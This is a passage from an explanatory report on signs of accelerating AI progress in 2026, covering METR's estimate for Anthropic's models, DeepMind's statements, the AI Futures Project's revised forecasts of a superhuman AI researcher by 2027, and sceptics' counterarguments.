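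Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic found it consistent with steady progress, and METR had called it "roughly on-trend". Mythos Preview could still have been a one-off jump, after which models continued at the old pace from a higher level, or the pace itself could have increased. If the old pace was 16 points a year and a single jump added eight, the total for that year would be 24 points, 1.5 times the old pace, even though the underlying pace had not changed. Distinguishing the two requires a longer series of releases. By November, METR's estimate that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 made a lasting change look more likely. Bot Mutiny adds that METR thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which partly supports Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview.

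Google DeepMind, too, reported in October that a model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored higher than expected on its internal index, which had otherwise risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It credited computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress because people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may concern different periods or models. Outsiders depend on the company to explain why a model scored well.

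### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of AI progress. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One of its milestones is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world.

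In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One reason for the new forecasts was that the forecasters had adjusted a parameter because Opus 4.6 had impressed them. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that better methods and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

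Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

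Their most important single piece of evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. They took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what METR's figures give if 80% of the measured rise is due to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a figure that high in November had less than a 4% chance. The surprise was therefore more than 4.6 bits, though the figure is a very uncertain estimate. If AI accounted for only 40% of the rise, the figure would be about 1.4.

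Forecasters can move part of the way toward a surprising estimate. Suppose a forecaster had a median of 1.25 for AI's contribution and gave a 4% chance to 1.7 or more. She reads METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a 90% interval, which gives 1.24 to 2.6 for AI's contribution. If she averages this with her forecast on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the more precise of the two, her new estimate is about 1.4. She would move all the way to 1.7 only if she no longer trusted her old forecast.

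Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which relied on different kinds of evidence.

| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress | METR's report on Anthropic | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Employees' impressions | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Anthropic's own graph | Late 2027 |
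| Keep only the model's simulated histories that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | METR's estimate, including its 80% guess | February 2027 |

Employees' impressions produced the latest date, although Lifland and colleagues worry that such reports are too optimistic. The earliest date depends on METR's guess of 80%. So the revision uses benchmark scores to measure how fast Anthropic's models have been improving, but relies on expert judgement to estimate how much of this is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, acknowledged possible modelling errors, and reached no strong conclusion about why their earlier model had been wrong.

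Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year, because AI is speeding up research. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who reconsidered after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. When people all rely on the same redacted METR report, their agreement adds little to the evidence in it.

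Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but soon decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's acceleration is evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that excels at research might still lack the data it needs to master other fields, and METR did not study that step. He also thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, not experiments. If he is right, AI's contribution is smaller than 80%, and the pace could slow when growth in the chip supply slows.

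A forecaster's record on benchmarks does little to settle the argument about superintelligence, including whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon surpass experts in everything else. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The people whose forecasts came closest on the mathematical olympiad may still be the right ones to ask about next year's test scores.
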